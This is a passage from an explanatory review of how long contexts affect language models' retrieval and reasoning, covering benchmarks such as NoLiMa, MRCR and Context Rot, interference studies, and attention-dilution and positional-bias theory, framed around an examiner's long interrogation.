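| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, conventional questions | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, conventional questions | 85.2% | 75.4% |
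| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |

On the conventional task, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B both lost about a tenth of their accuracy between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost half of its accuracy and Qwen3-4B lost nearly all of it.

A wrong answer on NoLiMa can have two causes. The model may have missed the sentence about Yuki, or it may lack the knowledge of where the Semper Opera House is. Missing knowledge may contribute to these small models' low scores at 4,000 tokens, but it doesn't explain all of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The study also tested a method that changes how the model handles position in the text according to the question, and this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. The method adds no knowledge of geography, so the model must already have had the necessary knowledge in many of the cases it had missed.

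Of the tests here, NoLiMa is the most like the cork question. To connect a plug in a bath with a block in a tank, the model has to understand why pressure from below matters. Without that understanding it has no reason to look for turn 17, so it is difficult to separate finding a statement from understanding it. The phrase "as qualified" gives the model a hint that a NoLiMa question would not include.

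### Answers with line numbers

A correct answer on NoLiMa could also be a lucky guess, or the model could have reached it without using the needle. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, dealt with this by numbering the lines of the text and making the model cite the ones it relied on, a method they call evidence-based generation. They score the answer and the citation separately.

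In one of their items, they put the fact that Stuart has been vegan for years on line 1,284 of a text compiled from books. The direct question is which character can't eat fish-based meals. The indirect question is which character can't eat Brandade, so the model also has to know that Brandade is a dish of salted cod. The team used four needles, two about a vegan and two about someone who is lactose intolerant, and put each at four depths, which makes 16 cases for each model at each length. They measured length in characters. A text of 100,000 characters is about 24,000 tokens, the length that an interrogation like the one about buoyancy reaches at turn 60. A million characters correspond to turn 600.

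This is how many of the 16 answers were right when the models also had to cite lines.

| Model | Direct, 10,000 characters | Direct, 100,000 | Direct, 1 million | Indirect, 10,000 | Indirect, 100,000 | Indirect, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
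| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 15 | too long | 16 | 14 | too long |

Most of these models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Even so, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did as well with a million characters as with a hundred thousand. When answers also needed the right citation, Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% on the indirect questions at the longest length, GPT-5 81% and GPT-4.1 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't take in a million characters, and at 500,000, well below its limit, it got only eight of the 16 indirect questions right.

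With only sixteen cases, a model that misses one of the four needles at every depth fails four cases and scores 25 points lower. This may be why Gemini 3 Flash seems to improve as the text grows.

The same team also tested whether models can combine two sentences. One says that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand, the other says that the company is based in Mumbai, and the question is which smart wearable came from a Mumbai company. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length up to a million characters, and Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 93% at every length up to 700,000. Combining two statements is evidently not what makes the NoLiMa questions hard for Sonnet 4.5. The Mumbai question repeats words from both sentences, while the question about Brandade repeats none from the line about Stuart.

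Banerjee and colleagues also show roughly how hard a needle can be to find. They had a program rank the 5,730 lines of the million-character text by similarity to the question. To be sure of including the evidence, the program had to return the top 96 lines for the direct questions and the top 890 for the indirect ones.

### Why a wrong answer need not mean a lost line

GLM-5.2's results show that a low score can mislead. In the shortest texts, about 2,000 tokens long, the model got every direct question right and half of the indirect ones wrong. It had clearly found the line about Stuart, since the direct questions depend on the same line. An examiner might conclude that the model doesn't know what brandade or cappuccino is made of.

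But the instructions had told the models to return only the answer and the line numbers. When Banerjee and colleagues dropped the citations and let the models write up to three sentences of reasoning before answering, GLM-5.2's score on the indirect questions rose by an average of 42.3 points across lengths. Part of the gain could come from dropping the citations, so they also tested reasoning with citations, and the score still rose by 23.6 points. GPT-5 gained only 5.9 points from reasoning without citations, probably because it already reasons before it answers. As with Claude 2.1, a small change to the prompt recovered answers that the model had seemed unable to give. An examiner who demands one-word replies is likely to see more such failures.

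In another version, the team added a sentence explaining what Brandade is, so that the text contained both halves of the argument. GPT-5 cited each half more than 95% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the person 64.6% of the time and the line about the food only 21.4%. The team treats this as uneven retrieval, but a model that learned what Brandade is during training doesn't need the line about the food and may not cite it. A missing citation is therefore weaker evidence that a model missed a statement than a wrong answer is.

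In the last variation, which bears directly on interrogations, the team replaced the explanatory sentence with a false one, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb, and told the models to go by the text alone. Average answer accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%. Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points, and only Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing. So a model can have a statement in its context and still answer from what it learned in training, such as the textbook version of Archimedes' principle.

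The haystacks in these tests also contain nothing that could be confused with the needle, only passages from unrelated books or random facts. A transcript is full of passages that resemble the one being sought.

### Picking out one of eight similar replies

Unlike NoLiMa, MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) includes passages that are easily confused with the target, and it is laid out as a conversation. In a long synthetic chat, the user makes several nearly identical requests, such as asking for a poem about penguins, with other requests in between, and gets a different poem each time. At the end, the model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third poem about penguins. Searching for "penguins" turns up all the poems, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

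OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in 2026, gives scores for a version with eight such replies.

| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

At 400 tokens a turn, a conversation reaches 256,000 tokens at turn 640. GPT-6 Astra can evidently pick out one of eight similar replies in a conversation many times longer than an examiner is likely to hold. GPT-5.6 Sol, another 2026 model, was much less reliable in the longest conversations, but its problems began far beyond turn 45.

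A general ability score would not have revealed this difference. The same page lists GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 on a general index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. The two are also close on one programming test, at 74.1% and 72.7%. GPT-6 Astra is well ahead in other areas, including advanced mathematics, so the models differ in more than retrieval. But retrieval can improve a great deal while a general score hardly changes, so an examiner can't infer one from the other.

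MRCR resembles an examiner's request to repeat an earlier answer, such as "Give me your second explanation of why submarines sink," but it tests only the repetition. The model doesn't have to apply the poem about penguins to a new case, and the user never withdraws or corrects a poem. The request also specifies exactly which reply to find. In the question about the cork plug, the model has to work out for itself that turn 17 matters, and a perfect MRCR score is no evidence that it will.

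OpenAI reports the best score that each model reached at any effort setting, and warns that results in ChatGPT may differ slightly from those in its research environment. An examiner who uses ChatGPT at a lower effort setting may therefore get worse retrieval than the scores in the table suggest.

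## Does extra text lower accuracy once the evidence has been found?

The best models of 2026 seldom fail to find a passage in a long conversation when the question specifies which one, but they may reason about it less well at turn 45 than at turn 5. In several experiments, extra text lowered accuracy even though the model could find everything it needed. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the amount of text or its content. An interrogation adds a lot of text, nearly all of it about the same subject.

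### The same puzzle in a longer text

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, on 300 true-or-false puzzles that each depend on two facts. One is the puzzle about Julie, Julian and Samantha that Veseli and colleagues later reused. When the puzzles were padded from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would score 50%. An interrogation reaches 3,000 tokens in its eighth turn.

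To test whether the padding had lowered accuracy simply by hiding the facts, the team also padded the puzzles with nothing but copies of the two paragraphs that contained the facts. Every paragraph was then relevant and the models had nothing to search for, yet accuracy still fell with length in all five models, though less in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, text that keeps repeating the same two paragraphs is unusual, and that may have caused some of the drop.

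With longer texts, the models also leaned more toward answering "false" and more often gave no answer, which the team counted as wrong. Asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy, but for every model except GPT-4 it helped about as much with short texts as with long ones, so their accuracy still fell as texts got longer.

### Models that can recite a problem but not solve it

Du and colleagues directly tested whether the models could still find the evidence. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put the evidence at the start of the context, one of the easiest places to find it. They then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the evidence and the question. In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure.

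The four kinds of problem were adding up three variables from a list of 50, school math with the reasoning steps supplied, multiple-choice questions from a broad exam called MMLU, and short programming tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Solved, no essays | Solved, 30,000 tokens of essays | Recited exactly, 30,000 tokens of essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 83.0% |
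| School math | 87.8% | 75.5% | 89.0% |
| Multiple choice | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |

On multiple choice, Llama ends up not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral-7B, the other open model in the study, did even worse on the sums. With 30,000 tokens of essays, it recited 99% of the problems perfectly but solved only 2%. That length nearly fills Mistral's 32,000-token window, but accuracy also drops at much shorter lengths. At 7,500 tokens, which an interrogation reaches at turn 19, Llama had already lost 59 of its 85 points on the sums.

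In one such failure, the problem says that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model restated all of this correctly and worked out that x2 is 100. It then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and couldn't answer. An examiner who saw that reply would probably conclude that the model can't do algebra.

The recitation test has a weakness, though. In the multiple-choice runs, the solving prompt asked for only the number of the right option, while the recitation prompt had the model copy out the problem first, which put the evidence right next to the answer. A model may be able to copy a passage on request and still make little use of it when it has to answer at once.

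### Blank space and masked text

Du and colleagues then tested whether the essays did harm by distracting the models. They replaced the essays with blank space, then moved the blank space to the front so that the evidence stood directly before the question. Finally, they put text back between the evidence and the question but masked it, blocking the model's attention to it. The model could then use only the evidence and the question, but it still treated them as thousands of tokens apart. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

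| Filler | Sums | School math | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Blank space between them | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Blank space before both | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked text between them | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

Mistral-7B lost 7.9 to 34.0 points with masked text. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, "independent of retrieval quality and without any distraction."

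The multiple-choice column supports them well, since accuracy falls by around 20 points whatever the filler. The other columns are harder to interpret. On the sums, moving the evidence next to the question recovered more than half of the accuracy lost with blank space, so distance matters as well as length. Masked text also lowered the math score more than readable essays did, although it should have lowered it less if masking only removed a distraction.

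Liu (2026), a different Liu from the one who led the 2023 study of position, tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. The task was to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of filler visible, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time. When the same filler was masked, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Masking lowered accuracy, probably because the gap it leaves in the text never occurs in training, so it is a poor way to measure the effect of length.

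Liu found that blank space lowered the same model's accuracy far more than other types of filler. On MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of filler, accuracy was 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space, compared with 59.1% without filler. Du and colleagues had chosen blank space as the least distracting filler they could think of.

The basic finding of Du and colleagues stands. Two small models lost a lot of accuracy on problems that they could nearly always recite, and Liu reproduced the loss with masked text on MMLU in two other models. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that length alone causes the loss. But Liu didn't test neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, so length alone may still affect reasoning in longer texts.

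### Larger and newer models

The large commercial models in the study by Du and colleagues lost far less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in math and no more than 3.1 on any other task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in math, and its biggest loss was 3.9. Claude lost 6.0 points in math and 4.8 in programming.

Claude's multiple-choice score is the exception. It fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so Claude probably failed to give a usable answer to many of the questions. The paper doesn't explain the result.

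Claude's scores for the sums are probably a misprint, because they are identical to its programming scores at every length. Both rows include 90.2%, which fits the programming test, where it is 148 correct answers out of 164. The other models' scores for the sums are all whole percentages. The text and the table also give different versions of Claude, 3.7 in one and 3.5 in the other.

The commercial models sometimes refused to recite, so the team did not test them on recitation. These models' small accuracy losses might therefore include some retrieval failures. The team ran every experiment once, and all five models are now old.

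Evidence on later models is more limited, but it suggests that the losses are usually small. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) covers three Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5. Removing only irrelevant text did not lower accuracy for any of them. On BABILong, the smaller Claude models did significantly better with three-quarters of the text removed, so the irrelevant text had evidently been lowering their accuracy.

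*Beyond Context Length* (2026) estimates how much scores drop from shorter to longer texts within a task, averaged over four models. The drop was 0.75 points when a question depended on a small part of the text and 1.64 when it depended on a large part. It was 1.13 points when the evidence was close together and 2.01 when it was scattered. The question about the cork plug needs evidence from turns 3 and 17, so extra text should lower accuracy on it somewhat more than on a question about a single turn, but a loss of two points would explain very few wrong answers.

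Average accuracy can hide larger losses on hard questions. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models attempted olympiad-level math problems after reading unrelated material. Most of the lost accuracy was on problems of medium and high difficulty, and accuracy on easy ones fell little. The models also reasoned less before answering. A few hundred tokens of unrelated text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts cut it by half. Earlier chat turns had a similar effect. The shorter reasoning may cause the drop in accuracy, though the two could also have a common cause. Either way, a model that answers easy checks correctly at turn 45 may still do worse on a hard question than it would have at turn 1.

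### Reciting first, then solving

If a long context harms the solving step, one remedy is to solve the problem in a short one. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant passages, then opened a new context with only those passages and the question. On math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays, so a few points of the gain are unrelated to length.

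The team tested GPT-4o on two sets of factual questions from RULER. The gains were smaller, 4 points at most, and one set showed none in the longest texts. The remedy also depends on the model finding the right passages. The team left out the RULER results for the open models because these models copied the wrong passages and did worse than before.

In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) automated the selection. Their system cuts the context into passages of about 140 tokens, ranks them using the model's own internal representations, and gives the highest-ranked ones back to the same model. On NoLiMa texts of 128,000 tokens, this raised accuracy from 1.0% to 24.8%. Giving the model more passages improved accuracy at first, because the needed one was more likely to be included, but beyond a certain number accuracy fell as irrelevant passages were included too.

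### Why this doesn't contradict the findings on position

Veseli and colleagues found that position affects reasoning mostly by making statements harder to find. Du and colleagues found that reasoning gets worse even when a model can find everything. Both can be right, because Veseli and colleagues compared places within a text and Du and colleagues compared whole texts of different lengths. A simple formula keeps the two effects apart:

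A = r × u + (1 − r) × g

The model's accuracy is A = ru + (1 − r)g, where r is the chance that it finds the evidence, u is the chance that it answers correctly once it has, and g is the chance that it answers correctly without the evidence, by luck or from memory. Position mainly changes r, while length can also lower u.

Suppose a model finds a statement 95% of the time at the start of a text and 85% of the time in the middle, and that g is 40%. If u is 90%, accuracy is 87.5% for statements at the start and 82.5% for those in the middle. If a longer text lowers u to 70% and changes nothing else, accuracy falls to 68.5% at the start and 65.5% in the middle. These are drops of 19 and 17 points, but the gap between the two positions shrinks from 5 points to 3. Extra length can therefore lower accuracy even when the position curve is flat.

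### Eighteen models and a business interest

Many researchers now call the drop in accuracy on long texts "context rot", after *Context Rot*, a report the software company Chroma published in July 2025. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models for the report, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, so it benefits if customers distrust long contexts. But the team published its code, so others can check the results.

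Most of the tests were variations on the needle test. In one, the team wrote eight needles for the same question, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. The better models handled all eight in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the loosely related needles. Added length alone made the same pair of question and needle go from easy to hard. The team also tried eleven positions for the needle and found no notable difference.

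The team also planted distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. One distractor contained a college professor's advice, and another contained the worst advice from a classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the differences between the distractors' effects grew as the text got longer. The Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a wrong one with confidence.

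The two distractors that appeared most often in wrong answers were the second and third on the team's list, the worst advice from the college classmate and the best advice from a high school classmate. Another distractor, which appeared less often, was a withdrawn statement, advice that the writer once thought was the best, "but not anymore." An examiner who withdraws a qualification leaves the same sort of sentence in the transcript.

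All 18 models did better when the background text was a shuffled set of sentences than when it was a coherent essay. The team had expected a stray sentence to stand out more in coherent text, and has no explanation for the result. If it carries over to interrogations, models may have more trouble finding a statement in a well-ordered interrogation than in a jumbled one of the same length.

The test closest to an interrogation used long chat histories. The models answered 306 questions, either from the full history of about 113,000 tokens or from a version of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the short version, and letting the models think first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to count the days between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. It answered that the dates weren't in the chat history,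 although they were.

That test shows how much a long history can lower accuracy, but it doesn't show which step fails, because the short version removes both the extra text and the need to search for the evidence. Claude's reply about the tomatoes looks like a retrieval failure or excessive caution.

The last test required no searching or reasoning. The models had to copy a text that repeated one word, such as "apple", up to 10,000 times, with a single "apples" somewhere in it. Every model did worse as the text grew. Some repeated the word until they hit their output limit, and Qwen3-8B at one point produced text about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. But the output grew with the input, and writing 10,000 identical words without losing count is a different task from giving a short answer at turn 45.

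### A problem buried among other problems

The largest accuracy losses in this literature come from burying the whole problem in other text, instead of just the evidence. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* placed a school math problem at the end or in the middle of a context filled with worked solutions to other math problems, unanswered math problems, or unrelated prose. With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle.

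The team then tested four newer models. Here is how they compare with MiMo-v2-Flash at 64,000 tokens, with accuracy at the end first and accuracy in the middle second.

| Model | Among worked solutions | Among unanswered problems |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96%, 8% | 98%, 4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100%, 68% | 84%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100%, 96% | 100%, 82% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94%, 96% | 98%, 64% |
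| GLM-5.1 | 96%, 98% | 100%, 50% |

Three of the four newer models had almost no trouble solving a problem placed among worked solutions. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all four lost 16 to 56 points of accuracy at every length. With 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose instead, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 98% when the problem came at the end and 100% when it was in the middle. Neither the position nor the amount of text lowered its accuracy by itself, and the model failed only when other math problems surrounded the one it had to solve.

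The wrong answers fit this pattern. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The matches at the end are mostly coincidence, since many of these problems have small whole numbers as answers.

It is unclear whether the models knew which problem to solve, because the paper doesn't include the prompt or describe how the target was marked. When the surrounding problems have worked solutions, a careful reader could identify the target as the only problem without one. When the target is among dozens of unanswered problems and isn't marked, nothing sets it apart, and the natural response is to answer the last problem or start at the top. With 8,000 tokens of worked solutions, every wrong answer from Qwen2.5-7B matched the answer to the last surrounding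 problem. With unanswered problems, such matches were rare. However, the models that gave other problems' answers more often also reached their output limit more often, as they would if they were working through the whole list.

The team put a second copy of the problem at the end of the context. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. A second copy in the middle helped less, and it didn't help Qwen2.5-7B at all. The team takes the recovery as evidence that position caused the loss of accuracy, but a copy at the end also tells the model which problem to solve, so an ambiguous prompt could equally explain the recovery. The team acknowledges that its evidence can't fully separate an effect of position from confusion with the other questions.

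The samples are also small. Each figure is based on 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to 14 points either way. When the team repeated one of the DeepSeek-V3.2 tests with a different sample, accuracy in the middle was 90% instead of 76%. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences between models, but not a fall from 96% to 8%.

In an interrogation, the newest question always comes last, so a model has little reason to answer an old one instead. But the confusion between similar items, which researchers call interference, does carry over to interrogations.

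### Amount and similarity

To separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its similarity to the evidence, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the length fixed and varied the similarity in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models a question with 20 short Wikipedia snippets, one of which contained the answer. At first, the other 19 resembled the evidence and were the ones a search program had ranked highest for the question. The team then replaced 15 of these with less relevant snippets of the same length.

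When given only the right snippet, Phi-2 answered 52.5% of the questions exactly. Its accuracy fell to 24.5% with 19 lookalike snippets and rose to 30.5% when only four of them remained. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 51.5% to 22.0% and then rose to 26.5%, though that rise could be chance. Removing most of the lookalikes recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, so the amount of text seems to account for the rest.

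The four remaining lookalikes may have done more harm than their number suggests. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the share of lookalikes from zero to 100% in texts of fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens. They measured how much of the total damage the first tenth does:

Drop ratio = (Acc₀ − Acc₁₀) / (Acc₀ − Acc₁₀₀)

For Qwen2.5-7B in the longest texts of one question set, accuracy fell when lookalikes made up 10% of the filler, and this drop was 58% as large as the drop when the filler was all lookalikes. If every lookalike did equal harm, it would have been only 10% as large. The pattern was similar in most of the other models and question sets.

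Gao and colleagues also show that the amount of extra text itself affects accuracy. They started with 131,000 tokens, a fifth of them lookalikes and the rest random Wikipedia passages, and gradually removed only the random passages, keeping the lookalikes at about 26,000 tokens. Accuracy rose as the text shrank, and down to 47,000 tokens it rose about as much as when they started with mostly lookalikes and removed those instead. Removing lookalikes was clearly better only once almost none were left.

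For these small models, adding a few lookalikes to a clean text does a lot of harm, and any further text adds to it. An interrogation about one subject produces lookalikes almost immediately. By turn 45 of the buoyancy transcript, nearly every turn since the qualification resembles it in some way. If the same pattern holds in conversations, which the team didn't test, tidying up a few of those turns would help much less than shortening the transcript.

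Padding can resemble the evidence in form or in content. Levy and colleagues found that padding from unrelated books mostly lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other puzzles of the same kind. They had excluded any paragraph that mentioned the people or things in the puzzle, so the similar padding had the same form as the evidence but could never suggest a different answer. This may explain why their finding seems to contradict the other results.

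In Liu's tests on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time when the filler gave secret codes only for things other than the river. When at least one sentence gave the river a different code, accuracy dropped to between 25% and 52%. The drop overstates the models' weakness, since nothing in the text indicated which of the river's codes was right, and a person would have had to guess too. The near-perfect scores are more informative because they show that, at least in short texts, a statement that merely resembles the evidence barely lowers accuracy.

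Similar and unrelated text also seem to have opposite effects on how long models reason. According to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models reason longer and answer less accurately when distractors resemble the question more closely, apparently because they reason about the distractors too. Unrelated text made the models in *Reasoning Shift* reason less. Long reasoning at turn 45 therefore doesn't show that a model has found the right turn.

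### When a statement replaces an earlier one

In an interrogation, a later statement often replaces or corrects an earlier one. A question about it then has a right answer, unlike the question about the river's two codes, but the model has to use the latest version and ignore the others. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories disrupt newer ones.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested language models by repeatedly changing the value attached to a name and then asking for the latest value. Accuracy fell toward zero in step with the logarithm of the number of changes, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. The decline did not level off, although it usually does in people after a while.

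*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, older statements disrupted recall of newer ones more than newer statements disrupted recall of older ones. Studies of people who learn pairs of words typically find the opposite.

If models treat an argument as they treat a list of changing values, we should expect errors like the reply about the cork, which applies the principle from turn 3 without the qualification from turn 17. But an interference test involves dozens of changes, and this argument has only one correction, so a current model may well handle it without trouble.

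An examiner can't count on noticing the mix-up from the tone of the reply, because more than 97% of the wrong answers in the study of 39 models showed no sign of uncertainty. Instructions to forget the earlier values, or to focus on the latest ones, brought only marginal improvements in *Unable to Forget*.

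## Why do position and length have these effects?

Researchers have proposed several causes, which lead to different predictions, though more than one can operate in the same model. If extra text does harm by competing for the model's attention, hiding that text from the model should undo the harm. If the harm comes from the distance between the evidence and the question, hiding the text won't help as long as the distance stays the same.

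### Attention weights have to add up to one

Each attention unit in a Transformer, known as a head, turns its scores into weights with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one token is relevant and scores s points higher than the other n − 1 tokens, which all have the same score z. Its weight is

w = e^(z+s) / (e^(z+s) + (n − 1)e^z) = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

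The score z cancels out, so the weight depends only on the lead s and the number of tokens. With a lead of 8, e^s is about 2,981, and the weight falls as the number of tokens grows.

| Tokens in the context | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 17,600 (turn 45 of the buoyancy transcript) | 0.14 |
| 30,000 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

This is context dilution in its simplest form. To keep w constant while n grows a hundredfold, s must rise by ln 100, or about 4.6. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result that doesn't assume equal scores. To guarantee a given weight, the relevant token's score lead over its strongest competitor must grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

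Lookalikes, tokens that score nearly as high as the relevant one, also reduce its attention weight. If m other tokens score at most Δ points below the relevant one, its weight can't exceed 1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ)). This limit is 0.21 for ten tokens that trail by one point and 0.03 for a hundred. A single token that trails by one point takes as much weight as about 1,100 tokens that trail by eight. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the first few lookalikes cause a large part of the damage.

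The formula describes a single attention head, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, spread over successive layers. Later layers can use the output of earlier ones to give the relevant token a bigger lead. A statement also consists of many tokens, whose weights add up. The figure of 0.14 therefore does not predict how well a model will do at turn 45. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on conversations of up to 512,000 tokens shows that a model can keep the lead large enough to find the right reply, at least when the question specifies which one to find.

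### Dilution measured inside a model

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the one document in its context that answers a question. The largest collection had 10,000 documents, about a million tokens. They compared the right document's contribution with the total attention output in the layer where the model begins to select its answer.

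| Documents in the context | Right document's share of the output | Right document named |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The total output shrank by only about a third, because material from wrong documents replaced material from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly. So for some questions a head identified the right document, but too little of its content reached the answer.

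If dilution is the cause, increasing the scores as the collection grows should help. The team trained a version that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, and accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%. According to *Softpick* (2025), a study of alternatives to softmax, Meta used such scaling in its Llama 4 models. In that study's test, though, the scaling raised accuracy from 73% to 87% at one text length and lowered it from 70.5% to 55% at the next.

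Dilution probably doesn't account for the whole fall in the table. The full collection contained about 24 lookalikes for each question, and the smaller collections contained only some of them, so the task got harder as well as longer. A conventional search program's score also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it compares the question with each document separately and so has no dilution. The model had also trained on only 256 documents at a time.

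### How the first tokens gain influence

Dilution explains the effect of length but not the effect of position, because the formula gives a relevant token the same weight wherever it stands. Position matters partly because of the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore influence every later one, while a token in the middle can influence only the second half of the text. Each further layer adds to the advantage of early tokens, because the later tokens in its input already carry information from them.

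A text of four tokens is enough to show the effect. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) simplifies attention by assuming that every token attends equally to all the tokens it can read. The table uses this simplification to show each token's share of the information at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

| Token | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with residual connections |
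|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25% | 52% | 26% |
| 2nd | 25% | 27% | 19% |
| 3rd | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| 4th | 25% | 6% | 39% |

After one layer, the first token makes up all of position 1, half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. The second layer averages these four positions, so the first token's share becomes (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or 52%. The fourth token is present only in position 4, so its share is (1/4) / 4, or about 6%.

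Real Transformers also have residual connections, so each layer adds its result to what was already at a position instead of replacing it. The last column assumes an even mix of old and new. The last token then keeps much of its own information, and the shares form a U-shape even though this toy model is untrained.

For long texts and H layers without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at position x, measured as a fraction of the text:

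ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer this is flat. With two or more, it rises without limit toward the start of the text.

To check the theory, Chowdhury took a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and measured how strongly a small change in each of 2,048 tokens affected the last position. The effect was already U-shaped in this untrained model, as it was in untrained GPT-2 models. A trained Qwen2 model had the same broad shape, with added sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

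### Does the U-shape need training?

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated the mask as a network of paths between tokens and proved that, with attention alone, all influence ends up on the first token as layers are added. Real models don't behave like that, and the team left this mismatch as an open problem. Chowdhury and a second group independently solved it by including residual connections.

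Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find the right item among eight. When the right item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favored early items, and more so with more layers. A U-shape appeared only when the right item in training was always first or last, and only in networks with position encodings, which give a model each token's position. These results may not contradict the U-shape in untrained models, because they measure accuracy, while Chowdhury measured influence and explicitly doesn't equate the two. A token can influence the output even if the model can't report what the token was.

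Influence from residual connections alone also explains less than it seems to. In the theory, only the last token has this influence, and in an interrogation that token is the end of the examiner's question, so turn 44 gains no clear advantage over turn 17. Large models of 2026 are almost equally accurate at every position in short texts, so training can evidently offset most of any positional bias the architecture starts with.

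### Attention sinks

In trained models, the first few tokens receive far more attention than their content seems to warrant. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) links these "attention sinks" to the causal mask's bias toward early positions. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

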